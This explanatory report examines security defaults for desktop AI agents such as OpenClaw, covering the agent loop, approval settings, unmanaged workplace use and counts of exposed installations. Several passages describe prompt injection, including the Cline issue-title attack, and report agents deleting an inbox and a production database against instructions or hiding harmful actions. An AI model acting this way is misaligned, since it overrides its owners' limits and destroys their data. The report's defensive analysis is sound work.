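# Secure Default Settings for AI Agents That Act on Users' Computers

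## How a desktop agent works and what a default setting decides

A desktop agent is a program on a user's computer in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. The model itself only turns text into more text, but some of the text it produces is instructions to the software, such as to read a file, open a web page or run a command. The agent can sort a mailbox or repair a program while the user is away, using the user's own files and accounts.

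Settings control who may give the agent instructions, which commands it may run, which passwords it can use and when it must ask a person first. The vendor chooses a default value for each setting, which applies after installation unless the user changes it. Good defaults protect even people who never open the settings, but which defaults are good depends on how the agent works internally.

### The loop

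A desktop agent works in a loop. With each request, the model receives a body of text called its context, then either writes a reply or emits a tool call. *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, from freeCodeCamp, describes a tool call as a structured request that names a tool and the parameters to run it with. Software around the model carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool or when something interrupts the run.

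The model acts on the computer only through ordinary program code, which can block any action before it runs. Settings can therefore limit what an agent does even though nobody can predict exactly what the model will write.

The user's request, a web page, an old conversation and the output of the last command all enter the model's context as text, and nothing forces the model to treat the web page only as information. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content the agent reads, which the model then follows as if the user had given them. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to disclose what else is in its context, and once the model complies, the summarising task no longer determines what the agent does next.

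### OpenClaw and its relatives

OpenClaw, a free and open-source agent, is the running example here because its documentation is public and researchers have studied it closely. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. In late January 2026 he renamed it twice within days, from Clawdbot to Moltbot after trademark complaints from the AI company Anthropic, and then to OpenClaw. In February he announced that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026. The project was already well known by then. Wang and colleagues reported that it had over 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them, so the count doesn't measure installations.

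Owners mostly talk to OpenClaw through chat services such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can run all day. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are narrower, working mainly on a programmer's project, where they edit files and run commands. One product can also run inside another. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers a kit that lets other developers embed Claude Code's loop in their own applications. OpenClaw can use Claude Code or Codex as its engine, so one vendor's permission settings may govern another vendor's agent. Consumer agents, such as Meta's Muse, are aimed at people who may never have edited a configuration file, so the defaults make up nearly all of their configuration.

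### From one email to one shell command

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides the software into seven parts: message channels, a gateway, skills and plug-ins, an agent runtime, memory, a model provider and local execution. A single email can involve nearly all of them. Suppose an accountant emails to ask for the March invoices. To find them, the agent has to use a shell command to list the contents of a folder on the owner's computer. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program.

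Email, including the accountant's message, reaches the agent only if the owner has connected an email account. OpenClaw supplies a one-time setup wizard for Gmail, after which the gateway starts a mail watcher every time it boots. Chat messages arrive through an adapter for each service, which checks the sender against an allowlist (a list of permitted senders) and refuses everyone else. An ordinary inbox, by contrast, accepts mail from anyone who knows the address.

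The watcher delivers the email to the gateway, the local server that accepts connections and passes orders to the parts that act. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the command line, the web interface and the owner's other devices connect to this same server. A new device needs approval, after which the gateway issues it a token, a secret string that the device presents the next time it connects. The gateway's settings determine which network address it listens on and what proof a connecting program must supply. These settings can stop an outsider who tries to connect, but they don't stop the email, because the watcher that delivers it is part of the owner's installation.

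OpenClaw next puts markers around the email's text to label it as external and untrusted. An early code change, *fix(security): prevent prompt injection via external hooks*, introduced these labels. Before that, email bodies went to the model as a trusted prompt. The owner can turn the labels off for Gmail, but the project advises doing this only for brief debugging. The labels help the model distinguish data from instructions, but the text remains in the model's context and the model may still act on it.

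Each email also gets its own conversation, so the accountant's request does not mix with the owner's earlier chats. But as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out, the agent that handles the mail keeps all of its tools and its access to the workspace. An owner who wants a real barrier can send mail to a second agent that has read-only tools or none, and pass only its summary to the main agent. Agents may message each other freely by default, so the owner also has to restrict the handover explicitly.

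The agent runtime, the part that manages the loop, then assembles the context. It combines OpenClaw's base instructions with start-up files, earlier conversation, the labelled email and the installed skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches the agent a task. More tools can come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. The runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions, as Suwansathit and colleagues note, so a bad skill starts with more authority than a bad email. Text that gets into the agent's long-term notes can return in a conversation weeks after the owner has deleted the message it came from.

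The runtime sends the whole package to the model provider's server, often run by another company, and the model returns a tool call to list the invoice folder. The tool policy determines which tools the model can request, and a profile meant for messaging can exclude the shell. A plug-in can also inspect each tool call before it runs. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, if one plug-in blocks a call, no other plug-in can reverse the block.

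If the call is allowed, another setting determines where it runs. In a sandbox, the operating system or a container limits the files, programs and network addresses the agent can use. A container is a closed-off environment with its own view of the file system. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the option of running tools inside a container while the gateway stays outside. Without a sandbox, the command runs on the owner's computer like any other program.

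One check remains before a command reaches the shell. OpenClaw's local execution component can compare the command with an allowlist of permitted commands, and it can show an approval prompt, which asks for the user's consent before the agent carries out an action. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes several modes, from refusing every command to running every command without asking.

The command runs, the file names go back into the context, and the model requests the next step, perhaps attaching a file to a reply. That call goes through the same loop, including any checks that apply to its tool.

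The same sequence would have followed if a stranger, rather than the accountant, had asked for the invoices and the model had complied.

### A broken program and a misled one

Ordinary software becomes dangerous when its code does something its programmers did not intend. OpenClaw has had many such flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a family of them in the command allowlist, which identified commands by parsing their text. A shell accepts several ways of writing the same command, and the parser did not recognise all of them, so forbidden commands could pass as permitted ones. A better design can remove the programmers' wrong assumption, and an update then fixes the flaw for everyone who installs it.

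In the case of the stranger and the invoices, the code works correctly. The agent has permission to list the folder and to send a reply, and each check returns the right answer. The fault lies in the model's choice, which controls what the software does. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that someone without its legitimate authority steers it into using that authority.

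Real incidents tend to combine instructions planted in text that a model reads with conventional vulnerabilities. Krebs on Security (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used a model to sort incoming problem reports on GitHub. An attacker filed a report with an instruction in its title to install a certain package, then used several conventional vulnerabilities to get a malicious package into Cline's official release. As a result, thousands of machines ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had not asked for. The security firm grith.ai compared this to a confused deputy. The conventional vulnerabilities have conventional repairs, but the first step worked because the model followed an instruction in the title of a report it was meant to sort.

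OpenClaw's maintainers make the same distinction in their security policy, which does not count a prompt injection as a vulnerability if the agent stays within its permitted tools. This is defensible, since there is no faulty line of code to report. It also makes published advisories a poor guide to the problem. Only 11 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected concern the agent's context, but this is weak evidence that models seldom follow strangers' instructions.

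Better models obey malicious instructions less often. OpenClaw's documentation cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count only attacks in which the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The same documentation gives success rates above 80 percent for human attackers who adapt to the defence they face. A better model lowers the chance that any one attack succeeds, but an attacker who can send a thousand emails can still succeed at a low rate per email. The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent has permission to do at that moment, which is determined by its settings.

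A rule that the user types into the chat is an instruction to the model, not one of those settings, although it can look like one. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox in bulk anyway. Krebs on Security reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her rule was one sentence in the model's context, and the model could fail to follow it. Software enforces an approval setting between the tool call and the action, holding any command the setting covers until a person answers, whatever the model has written.

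### What counts as a default

A product is secure by default if the vendor ships it with the protective setting already on, so that weakening it takes a deliberate step. The phrase applies to each setting separately, so an agent can be secure by default in who may connect to it but not in what it may run.

A security option is a default protection only if it is on in a fresh installation. Anthropic builds a sandbox for shell commands into Claude Code, and the user types a command to open its panel and choose a mode. A buyer cannot tell from this whether the sandbox is on when the product is first installed. On Windows, the sandbox also requires an additional Linux layer or a container. A recommendation in the manual is weaker still, because it can help only the people who read it. OpenClaw's sound advice to give untrusted mail to a separate reader agent is one example.

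At the other extreme, some limits are ones the user cannot remove. OpenClaw's gateway closes any connection that does not begin with the proper handshake. The project lists this rule as an invariant and offers no setting to turn it off. In companies, an administrator can impose managed settings that the machine's user cannot override. A default falls between these fixed limits and an optional setting. It protects people who do nothing and lets everyone else change it, which suits a tool whose owners want very different things from it.

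The table again follows the email's path, with two rows for the direct routes into the agent. It shows the state of each setting, according to OpenClaw's documentation, if the user changes nothing else.

| Point on the path | State without any change by the user |
| --- | --- |
| Mail reaches the agent | Off until the owner runs the Gmail setup |
| Another computer connects to the gateway | Not possible on a regular installation, which listens only to programs on the same machine; container images listen more widely |
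| A stranger sends a direct chat message | Most channels answer with a pairing code and do not process the message |
| Email text enters the context | Labelled as untrusted |
| A tool runs in a sandbox | No |
| A command on the owner's computer must match an allowlist | No |
| A command on the owner's computer needs approval | No |
| A run stops by itself | After 48 hours |

Nearly all of OpenClaw's protective defaults cover the entrances to the system. OpenClaw's *Security* calls them "conservative defaults" and tells users who keep them that they are "in good shape". That description is reasonable for the entrances but hard to accept for the execution of commands. The edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* that shipped with version 2026.5.7 names the mode without approvals "YOLO" and states that it is the default on the owner's computer. The later documentation keeps the same values. If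 an approval prompt is due and nobody is there to answer it, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. That is the right choice, but it has no effect on ordinary commands while the prompts are off.

The rationale for this arrangement is that OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator for each gateway, as with a personal assistant. If a strict check ensures that every order comes from the owner, checking each command as well can seem like a nuisance, and an agent that stops to ask about every folder is less useful. But an agent that reads mail also takes in text from other people, and the project acknowledges in its pages on prompt injection that such content is a threat even when only the owner can message the agent. The defaults therefore suit an agent that reads nothing from anyone but its owner, which is not how most people would want to use one.

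The effect of a default depends on how many people keep it, and there is little evidence on this for desktop agents. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device with no isolation: "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop". Wilson is an experienced observer, but he was giving an impression rather than a count. Another finding in the same article could suggest that some people change the defaults. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, which a regular installation with today's defaults would not produce. Some owners may have loosened a safe setting, while others may have installed a container image or an older version that was open from the start. These cases cannot be distinguished by a search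 from outside. Measuring how often people keep a default would require the settings from a sample of installed agents and a record of each version's defaults.

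## What changes when people install agents without their IT department

In most companies, IT staff test a program and change the settings they dislike before installing it on employees' machines, so a weak default may never reach anyone. An unmanaged agent is one that somebody installs without the approval or administration of the organisation whose data it can reach. The vendor's defaults then apply to the employer's files too.

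Security professionals call this shadow AI, after shadow IT, the older term for technology that employees use without permission. Desktop agents are easy to adopt this way. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* points out that OpenClaw can be installed without administrator rights, so withholding those rights, a common restriction on company laptops, does not stop it.

### Managed and unmanaged agents

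An approved agent usually arrives as part of a system the company already runs. Walt Powell, who advises security chiefs at the IT company CDW, describes the controls such a system provides in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. On a platform such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the corporate directory supplies the identities, the logs feed central monitoring, and someone has vetted the connectors (ready-made links to other services). OpenClaw has only whatever controls its host machine provides.

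| Question | Centrally approved agent | Unmanaged agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews it? | IT and security staff, before release and when someone adds a connection | The employee, if anyone |
| Whose identity does it act under? | Ideally its own, with permissions chosen for the task | The employee's, with whatever access the employee has given it |
| What can security staff see? | Its actions, in the company's central log | Traces that resemble the employee's own work |
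| Who sets its policy? | An administrator | The vendor, through the defaults, and then the employee |

The middle column describes an agent that a company manages well, and many companies don't meet that standard. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey report from a company that sells login and identity software, only 34 percent of executives said their organisation always applies the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to people. Michael Scott, security chief at the software company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that when he audits an agent, he first wants to know whether it has its own identity or borrows the user's. He says excessive permissions are not uncommon, especially among agents that borrow the user's identity. An approved agent running on an employee's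 login therefore shares one of the main weaknesses of an unmanaged one. Immuta lets employees build their own agents but reviews each one before release and again before it gains a new integration.

The vendor's choices matter most in the last row of the table. An administrator who dislikes OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval can turn on approval prompts for five hundred employees at once, but without an administrator, each employee has to find the setting, understand it and accept the interruptions.

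### What the security tools record

Suppose a saleswoman's company laptop has an unmanaged agent connected to her work email and files. She asks it to turn a customer's contract into slides. The agent finds an online conversion service, uploads the contract and saves the resulting slides. She never learns the name of the service. Three of the company's security systems could have detected the upload.

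Endpoint protection is software on the laptop that watches programs for signs of an attack. It typically records that a process started under the user's name and opened a network connection, and it may also record which file the process read and which program launched it. An analyst who already suspected an agent could use these records to trace the activity back to it. But the process shows no signs of being malicious software, and similar processes run all day on a programmer's machine.

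The firewall, which controls traffic between the company's network and the internet, records the time, the laptop's address, the destination and the amount of data. Encryption hides the contract unless the company decrypts traffic for inspection. The agent's exchanges with its model also reveal little. TechTarget says OpenClaw produces no distinctive network signature that standard monitoring would flag. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a research paper, explains that companies built their network controls for employees who paste text into a chatbot's web page. Agents, it says, instead reach models through programming interfaces, relays or software on the laptop.

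The third system is the identity provider, the service that checks employees' logins and gives them access to other applications. It recorded her login that morning. If she connected the agent through OAuth, a standard that lets one application access an account without the password, there should also be a record of her consent from the day she set it up. The upload leaves no entry because the conversion service doesn't require a company login. If she used an API key, a token that a service issues for use by programs, there may not even be a consent record. In *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, Columbus (2026) notes that with Muse, an employee who supplies an API key creates no OAuth grant, so controls that monitor only OAuth grants miss the connection. Security staff would have to check the records of who issued the key and the connected service's own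 audit trail.

The saleswoman is the only person named in these records, because the agent acted through her account. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* describes the general problem that current login and permission systems cannot distinguish a person from an agent using that person's credentials. The article proposes composite identities, which tie the agent's identity to that of the person instructing it, so that a service can check and log both.

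The records would look the same if she had uploaded the contract by hand, or if a sentence hidden in the contract had told the agent to send it somewhere. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the agent's history, including her request, the text the agent had read and the tool call that followed. If an unmanaged agent keeps that history, it is on the laptop or with the vendor, and security staff do not know to ask for it.

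Some arrangements leave even fewer traces. Each Muse account has a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud. An upload from it does not cross the company's firewall or start a process on the laptop. Token Security (2026), an identity security vendor, describes an employee who runs OpenClaw on a personal laptop or Mac Mini, gives it orders over WhatsApp and connects it to the company's Slack workspace, including internal channels, messages and files. The company would normally have no endpoint protection on that machine, so any traces would most likely be in Slack's own logs.

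### How common unmanaged agents are

Most published figures cover AI tools in general, including chatbots in a browser tab. The best-known recent figure is from Reco (2026), which sells software for discovering and controlling agents and other applications. Reco analysed anonymised data from its platform at 62 large enterprises between January 1 and August 1, 2026, and reported that 80 percent of AI tools ran without IT oversight, meaning that Reco saw them in use without approval from IT or security staff.

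This figure is a share of tools, so readers can infer little from it about the share of people or of work. A browser extension with one user counts as much as the company chatbot with ten thousand. Reco notes that the approved tools tend to be the prominent ones, while the unapproved ones form a long tail. By comparison, Reco found that companies had authorised 79 percent of third-party applications, which suggests that these firms do review software but that the process has not kept up with AI tools. Reco's figure of 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees is harder to use because it refers to small and midsize companies, although the sample in the stated method consists of large ones.

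For an Okta survey, the research firm Apprize360 questioned 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. Fifty-two percent of the workers said they had used an AI tool at work without "explicit approval" from IT or security staff, and 24 percent said they did so regularly. Meanwhile, 90 percent of the executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into the AI tools in use.

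Executives may well be overconfident, as Okta concludes, but the two survey results do not establish it. Okta treats the results as contradictory, but an executive can know about unapproved use without having approved it, and Okta does not report that the two groups worked for the same companies. The wording is also broad. "Ever" includes a single experiment, and a tool can lack "explicit approval" because nobody at the firm has ruled on it. An Okta adviser told Raconteur that ChatGPT could count as unapproved at a firm that subscribes to Claude. All the workers surveyed had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52 percent figure does not describe office workers in general. In the same report, Okta recommends a product it sells for discovering shadow agents.

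The survey results vary widely by country, from 67 percent in the United States to 31 percent in France. But if workers are distributed across countries in the same proportions as the full sample, the French figure is based on about fifty people.

Surveys by other vendors used different definitions and produced similar or lower numbers. In a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees, between a fifth and a third of workers were outside their IT department's governance of AI, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026). The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 5,200 desk workers and found that 52 percent had downloaded apps of any kind without IT approval, according to BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage AI and SaaS use safely*. That matches Okta's percentage, though the questions differ. The match may be a coincidence, but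 it is consistent with the idea that people treat AI tools much as they treat other software.

The evidence is thinner for agents that act on a machine. Token Security reported, after less than a week of analysis, that 22 percent of its customers had employees actively using OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. A customer with thousands of employees presumably counts toward that figure even if only one of them uses the program. *ClawdBot's Rapid Rise*, a forum summary by nhi-mgmt-group, cites another vendor, Noma Security, as reporting that 53 percent of enterprises had granted the program unauthorised access. The two companies probably counted different things among different customers, and neither figure is a sound estimate for businesses as a whole.

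The software company AvePoint and Osterman Research asked 750 enterprise leaders about AI tools and agents separately. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 17.6 percent of organisations could not tell whether employees used unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3 percent a year earlier, and that 21.1 percent could not account for unapproved agents. Because these figures measure what organisations do not know, they do not show how common unapproved use is. They do suggest that agents are somewhat harder to detect than AI tools in general, as we would expect from the saleswoman's case.

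Programmers probably install agents without their IT department far more often than other employees do. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a vendor's count from nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server and 43 percent ran two or more AI coding environments. Some of those MCP servers were missing from the central inventory. An MCP server is a fairly good sign of an agent, but the count does not measure how many agents lacked approval.

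All of these counts of agents come from companies that sell products to address the problem, and the research paper also relies on a vendor for its numbers. It is fairly safe to say that many firms have unmanaged agents, since a firm needs only one user to be counted. It remains unknown how many employees run these agents and what company data the agents can access.

### Whether to forbid them

Some organisations have told staff to keep OpenClaw off their machines. Infosecurity Magazine, citing media reports, says Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises warned employees in early March 2026 (misprinted as 2025) against installing it on office devices. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* makes the stronger claim that China banned it from government systems. Both accounts are second-hand. Official opinion in China was mixed.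 A month before the reported warnings, thousands of people attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's municipal health commission.

When OpenClaw was new, Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly advised companies to prohibit it because it had no security model. None of the surveys above measured how many did.

The usual objection to a ban is that employees will hide their use. David Shepherd, an executive at the software company Ivanti, argues that employees already find workarounds and that blanket restrictions can make them more secretive. Ivanti found that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it from their employer. TechRadar cites a Software AG survey in which 46 percent of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools even after an explicit ban.

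Even if 46 percent would carry on, a ban might still stop many of the rest, which would be a substantial reduction for a program that can run commands and read mail. Survey answers about hypothetical bans are also a poor guide to behaviour. And the figure covers AI tools in general, including chatbots that employees can use on their private phones without anyone being able to stop them. An agent that needs the files on a company laptop has to run there or connect to a company account, and the company can block both to some extent.

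Workers who use unapproved tools mostly know the rules but find them inconvenient, so a stricter ban with no alternative would probably persuade few of them. In Okta's survey, only 6 percent of these workers said they had not known they needed approval. They said it was easier to use their own accounts (80 percent), that their team already did so (78 percent), that approval was too slow or difficult (57 percent) and that the approved tools did not meet their needs (49 percent). TechTarget recommends allowing OpenClaw under certain conditions: named teams, an isolated machine, purpose-built credentials with minimal permissions and an internal list of vetted skills. A company can do this and still forbid every other installation, as long as the permitted route is quick enough for people to use.

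### Whether the risk is only inherited

Others argue that agents add no fundamentally new risk. ITWeb's *Every agent is a database user* calls them the oldest kind of risk, a login with more permission than anyone approved, now running at machine speed. Cosgrove's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (2026) also argues that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026) ranks personal agents as the easiest kind to govern because they work within their user's permissions, have an obvious owner, and lose access when the user does. It presents agents shared by several teams as a greater concern, because these often hold broader permissions than any of the people they serve.

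A user's permissions limit what an agent can reach. An agent running on a saleswoman's login cannot open a folder that she cannot open, and if her company reduces her permissions, it reduces the agent's too. ITWeb describes an agent that deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent's instructions prohibited the deletion, but its access token allowed it. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss whatever the model did.

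According to SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era*, 96 percent of employees do not fully use the access they have. Companies have tolerated this excess access because people rarely look through folders they do not need. An agent working around the clock may try all of them, so permissions that were harmless in practice can become risky. The 96 percent figure does not measure how much access goes unused, so it is better evidence that agents increase the risk than of how much they increase it.

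Reco objects that an agent can combine a tool that reads files with one that reaches the internet, creating a way out for data that nobody approved. Of 500 published MCP servers it examined, 62 percent had both abilities in one package. That alone is not decisive, since an employee can also read a file and upload it. But the agent may do so because it is following instructions in text that a stranger wrote. People fall for fraudulent emails too, but an employee who got an email asking for every contract in the folder would have some chance of finding it odd.

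The Hacker News' reasons not to worry also depend on somebody knowing that the agent exists. The agent's owner is obvious only to colleagues who know about it. When the owner leaves the company, IT staff close her account, but an API key she created may keep working until someone revokes it, and documents the agent has copied to a private laptop stay there. The user's permissions still limit the damage an unmanaged agent can do, but the damage is more likely to reach that limit and less likely to be noticed.

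### What a vendor can build in

A vendor can build an agent that employers can find and control even when employees install it without permission. The most direct way is to support managed settings. When the agent starts, it looks for a policy file in a location that only the machine's administrator can write to, and the values in that file override the user's. IT staff can put the file on every company laptop before anyone installs the agent, through the device-management software they already use to configure machines remotely. An employee who later installs the agent without asking will find approval prompts switched on, or see a notice that the company does not allow the program.

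The method does not work on a private laptop, which has no such file, and a determined user of an open-source agent can remove the code that looks for it. Okta's list of reasons suggests that most people who use unapproved tools want convenience, and that few of them would go to that trouble.

OpenClaw 2.0 added features aimed at companies. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports that these include role-based permissions, approval controls, auditing, stronger sandboxing and shared sessions for teams. They help an organisation that runs OpenClaw for its employees. They do much less about a private copy, because the employee who installs it is also its administrator and can presumably assign herself any role. They may help with unmanaged use mainly indirectly, by giving IT departments a version they can approve.

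Developers can make an agent easy to find by giving it a verifiable publisher's signature, listing it among the operating system's installed programs under a stable name, and having it report its version and main settings when device-management software requests them. Otherwise, security staff have to infer its presence from traces. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents an open detector that does this. There seems to be demand for ways to find agents, since ITWeb notes that Microsoft's security programme for its November 2026 conference includes the question of whether companies can find the agents on staff laptops.

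The gap in a current product is best documented for logs. Muse gives each user an audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do. Columbus found no equivalent for employers in Meta's launch documentation or in the product. There was no export to a central security log, no console for administrators and no link to data-loss prevention, the software that monitors for confidential material leaving a company. Meta did not respond before publication. The article appeared two weeks after the launch of a consumer product, just after Meta had patched a flaw in its Mac app, so Meta may add some of these features later. But Muse had passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, and any of those users can connect a work mailbox. Columbus tested it only with a personal Google account, so it is unclear whether a company's existing controls would detect such a connection.

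A log that could settle the saleswoman's case would contain her request, the documents the agent read, each tool call with its destination, and any approval she gave. The agent should promptly send the log to storage where it cannot change it, because a log the agent can edit is unreliable evidence. A complete log would also include private conversations, and employees might avoid a product that passes all of them to their employer. A reasonable default for a work machine would be to export the tool calls and destinations but withhold the conversation text unless it is needed for an investigation.

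That compromise is easier if the agent separates work from private life. If it had two profiles, each with its own tokens, memory and log, the employer could set policy for the work profile without ever seeing the private one. In Token Security's example, the company's Slack would accept a connection only from a work profile, which the company could shut off when the employee leaves. The work profile could also start with less access than its owner has. ITWeb reports that Microsoft's identity team argued in October 2026 for starting a new agent with no permissions and adding only those an approved task requires, for a limited time. Scott argues for much the same thing when he calls agents lower-trust identities. Under that design, the saleswoman's agent could have read the one contract she chose, but it would have needed separate permission to upload it to an unfamiliar service.

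## How often deployed agents are exposed and attacked

Separate profiles and narrow permissions make agents somewhat less convenient, and how much convenience users should give up depends partly on how often anyone attacks an agent. In February 2026 the press reported first 40,000 and then 135,000 OpenClaw installations open to the internet. These figures count agents that a stranger can find, not attacks, and an attacker who finds an agent still has to take several more steps to break into it.

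### Five quantities

Reports on agent security tend to slide between five quantities.

| Quantity | An agent counts if | Who could count it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed | It is on somebody's computer | The vendor, from accounts or update checks |
| Exposed | Anyone on the internet can reach its control interface | A company that scans the internet |
| Vulnerable | It has a flaw that an attacker could exploit | Someone who knows its version and settings |
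| Attacked | Somebody has tried to misuse it | The owner or vendor, from logs |
| Compromised | An attempt has succeeded | An investigator with access to the machine or its accounts |

The quantity in each row is not a subset of the one above it. An agent on a laptop behind a home router is not exposed, but a stranger can still attack it by sending an email that it reads, and may not need a flaw in the code to do so. Conversely, an exposed control panel may require a token that no stranger has. One row therefore can't be estimated from another by assuming a typical percentage; someone has to measure that percentage first.

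### How a scan recognises an agent

Scanning companies such as Censys and Shodan try to connect to addresses across the public internet and record the responses. OpenClaw's gateway normally uses port 18789 (a port is a number that directs a connection to a particular program on a machine). The gateway serves a web page where the owner can change settings and read old conversations. The scanner stores the page's title, browser icon and other details. According to Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026), anyone who knows a detail unique to one product can search the stored records for every machine that shows it. This doesn't require logging in to any of the machines.

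The number of agents a scan finds depends heavily on which identifying detail it searches for. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* publishes its search query, which looks for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The search found 21,639 instances on January 31, 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. The project had adopted the name OpenClaw two days before, so the search missed panels that already had the new title, which belonged to the owners who updated fastest. It also covered separate records for machines and websites, so an installation with its own domain name could have matched twice.

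In *Beyond the Hype*, SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, found 24,034 instances by searching for their title and later found 40,214 by searching for their icon. The icon search uses a short code calculated from the image file, which is the same for every identical copy. SecurityScorecard describes the difference as growth that its researchers watched in real time over 24 hours. Some of it may be growth, but most of it probably came from the change of method, because only 23,505 of the instances showed an active control panel, slightly fewer than the title search had found.

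IP addresses distort the counts too. Internet providers often reassign them, so one agent can appear under several in a month. Several agents can also share one address. The first edition of SecurityScorecard's report had 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Some of these instances may have been decoys that researchers put online to see who attacks them, because a good decoy shows the same title and icon as a real instance. SecurityScorecard states that its instances are neither decoys nor tests but does not explain how it checked.

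A stored record can also remain after the owner switches the machine off, and some machines stay on although nobody uses them. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports Censys data on four widely used business products. Between January 2024 and May 2026, the oldest versions' share of each product's exposed installations changed by about one percentage point or less, probably because the owners had abandoned those installations. Some exposed OpenClaw instances may likewise be abandoned weekend experiments on rented servers. Attackers could still want them, since the tokens on a forgotten server may work for a long time.

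Scans also miss some agents. Many owners reportedly use Cloudflare Tunnels, a service that provides remote access without opening the machine directly to the internet, and Censys knew of no authoritative figure for how many. The paper *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's scanning system so that researchers can use its data soundly, but no scanner can count agents that do not respond to it.

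These errors are tolerable in a snapshot, but they accumulate in a list that nobody prunes. Suppose 50,000 agents are open at any time and 10,000 move to a new address each week. After 20 weeks, a list that keeps every address has 250,000 entries, even though only 50,000 agents are open.

### The OpenClaw counts compared

The early scans agree more closely than the headlines suggest. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of open control panels when the program was only beginning to spread. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), published by the security company Hunt.io on February 3, found 17,470 with a title search, close to the counts from title searches by Censys and SecurityScorecard. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8, but this is a total for the whole period and should exceed a count taken at one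 time. The Shodan search that Mynavi News reported on February 12 returned only 4,765, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts unless Shodan had scanned fewer of the machines or the search was narrower.

The larger claims are more doubtful. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, attributes the 135,000 figure to SecurityScorecard's researchers and calls it a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. New installations are unlikely to have tripled the total within a day, so the company more likely changed what it was counting. The current online edition of SecurityScorecard's report gives 42,900 addresses, up from 28,663 in the first edition, and does not mention 135,000.

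The claim of 250,000 comes from a public list called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) reports that the list has 250,586 entries and that each entry records whether the agent is active, which suggests that some are not. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) reports 605,904 entries in a list of the same name and describes them as active. If they were all active at once, Censys's April count would have covered only about a seventh of them. A list that keeps old addresses would explain the gap, but this is an inference.

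Claw Times reports that Etay Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, ran a live Censys search during an interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference and found almost half a million OpenClaw instances, up from 230,000 the week before. Censys's own figure for April 7 was 85,478. Both numbers come from Censys data, so the searches must have differed. For example, a search for the word "OpenClaw" anywhere in a record would return many more results than a search for control panels.

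The most recent count is 37 percent below the April figure. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that Censys found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, in a report with data through July. Both numbers appear to come from the same Censys report, so a difference in method is less likely to explain the drop. Owners may have closed their panels, moved them behind tunnels or stopped using the program, and only the last would mean fewer agents in use.

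| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 31 | Censys | Panels with either of two older titles | 21,639 |
| February 3 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Instances by title | 17,470 |
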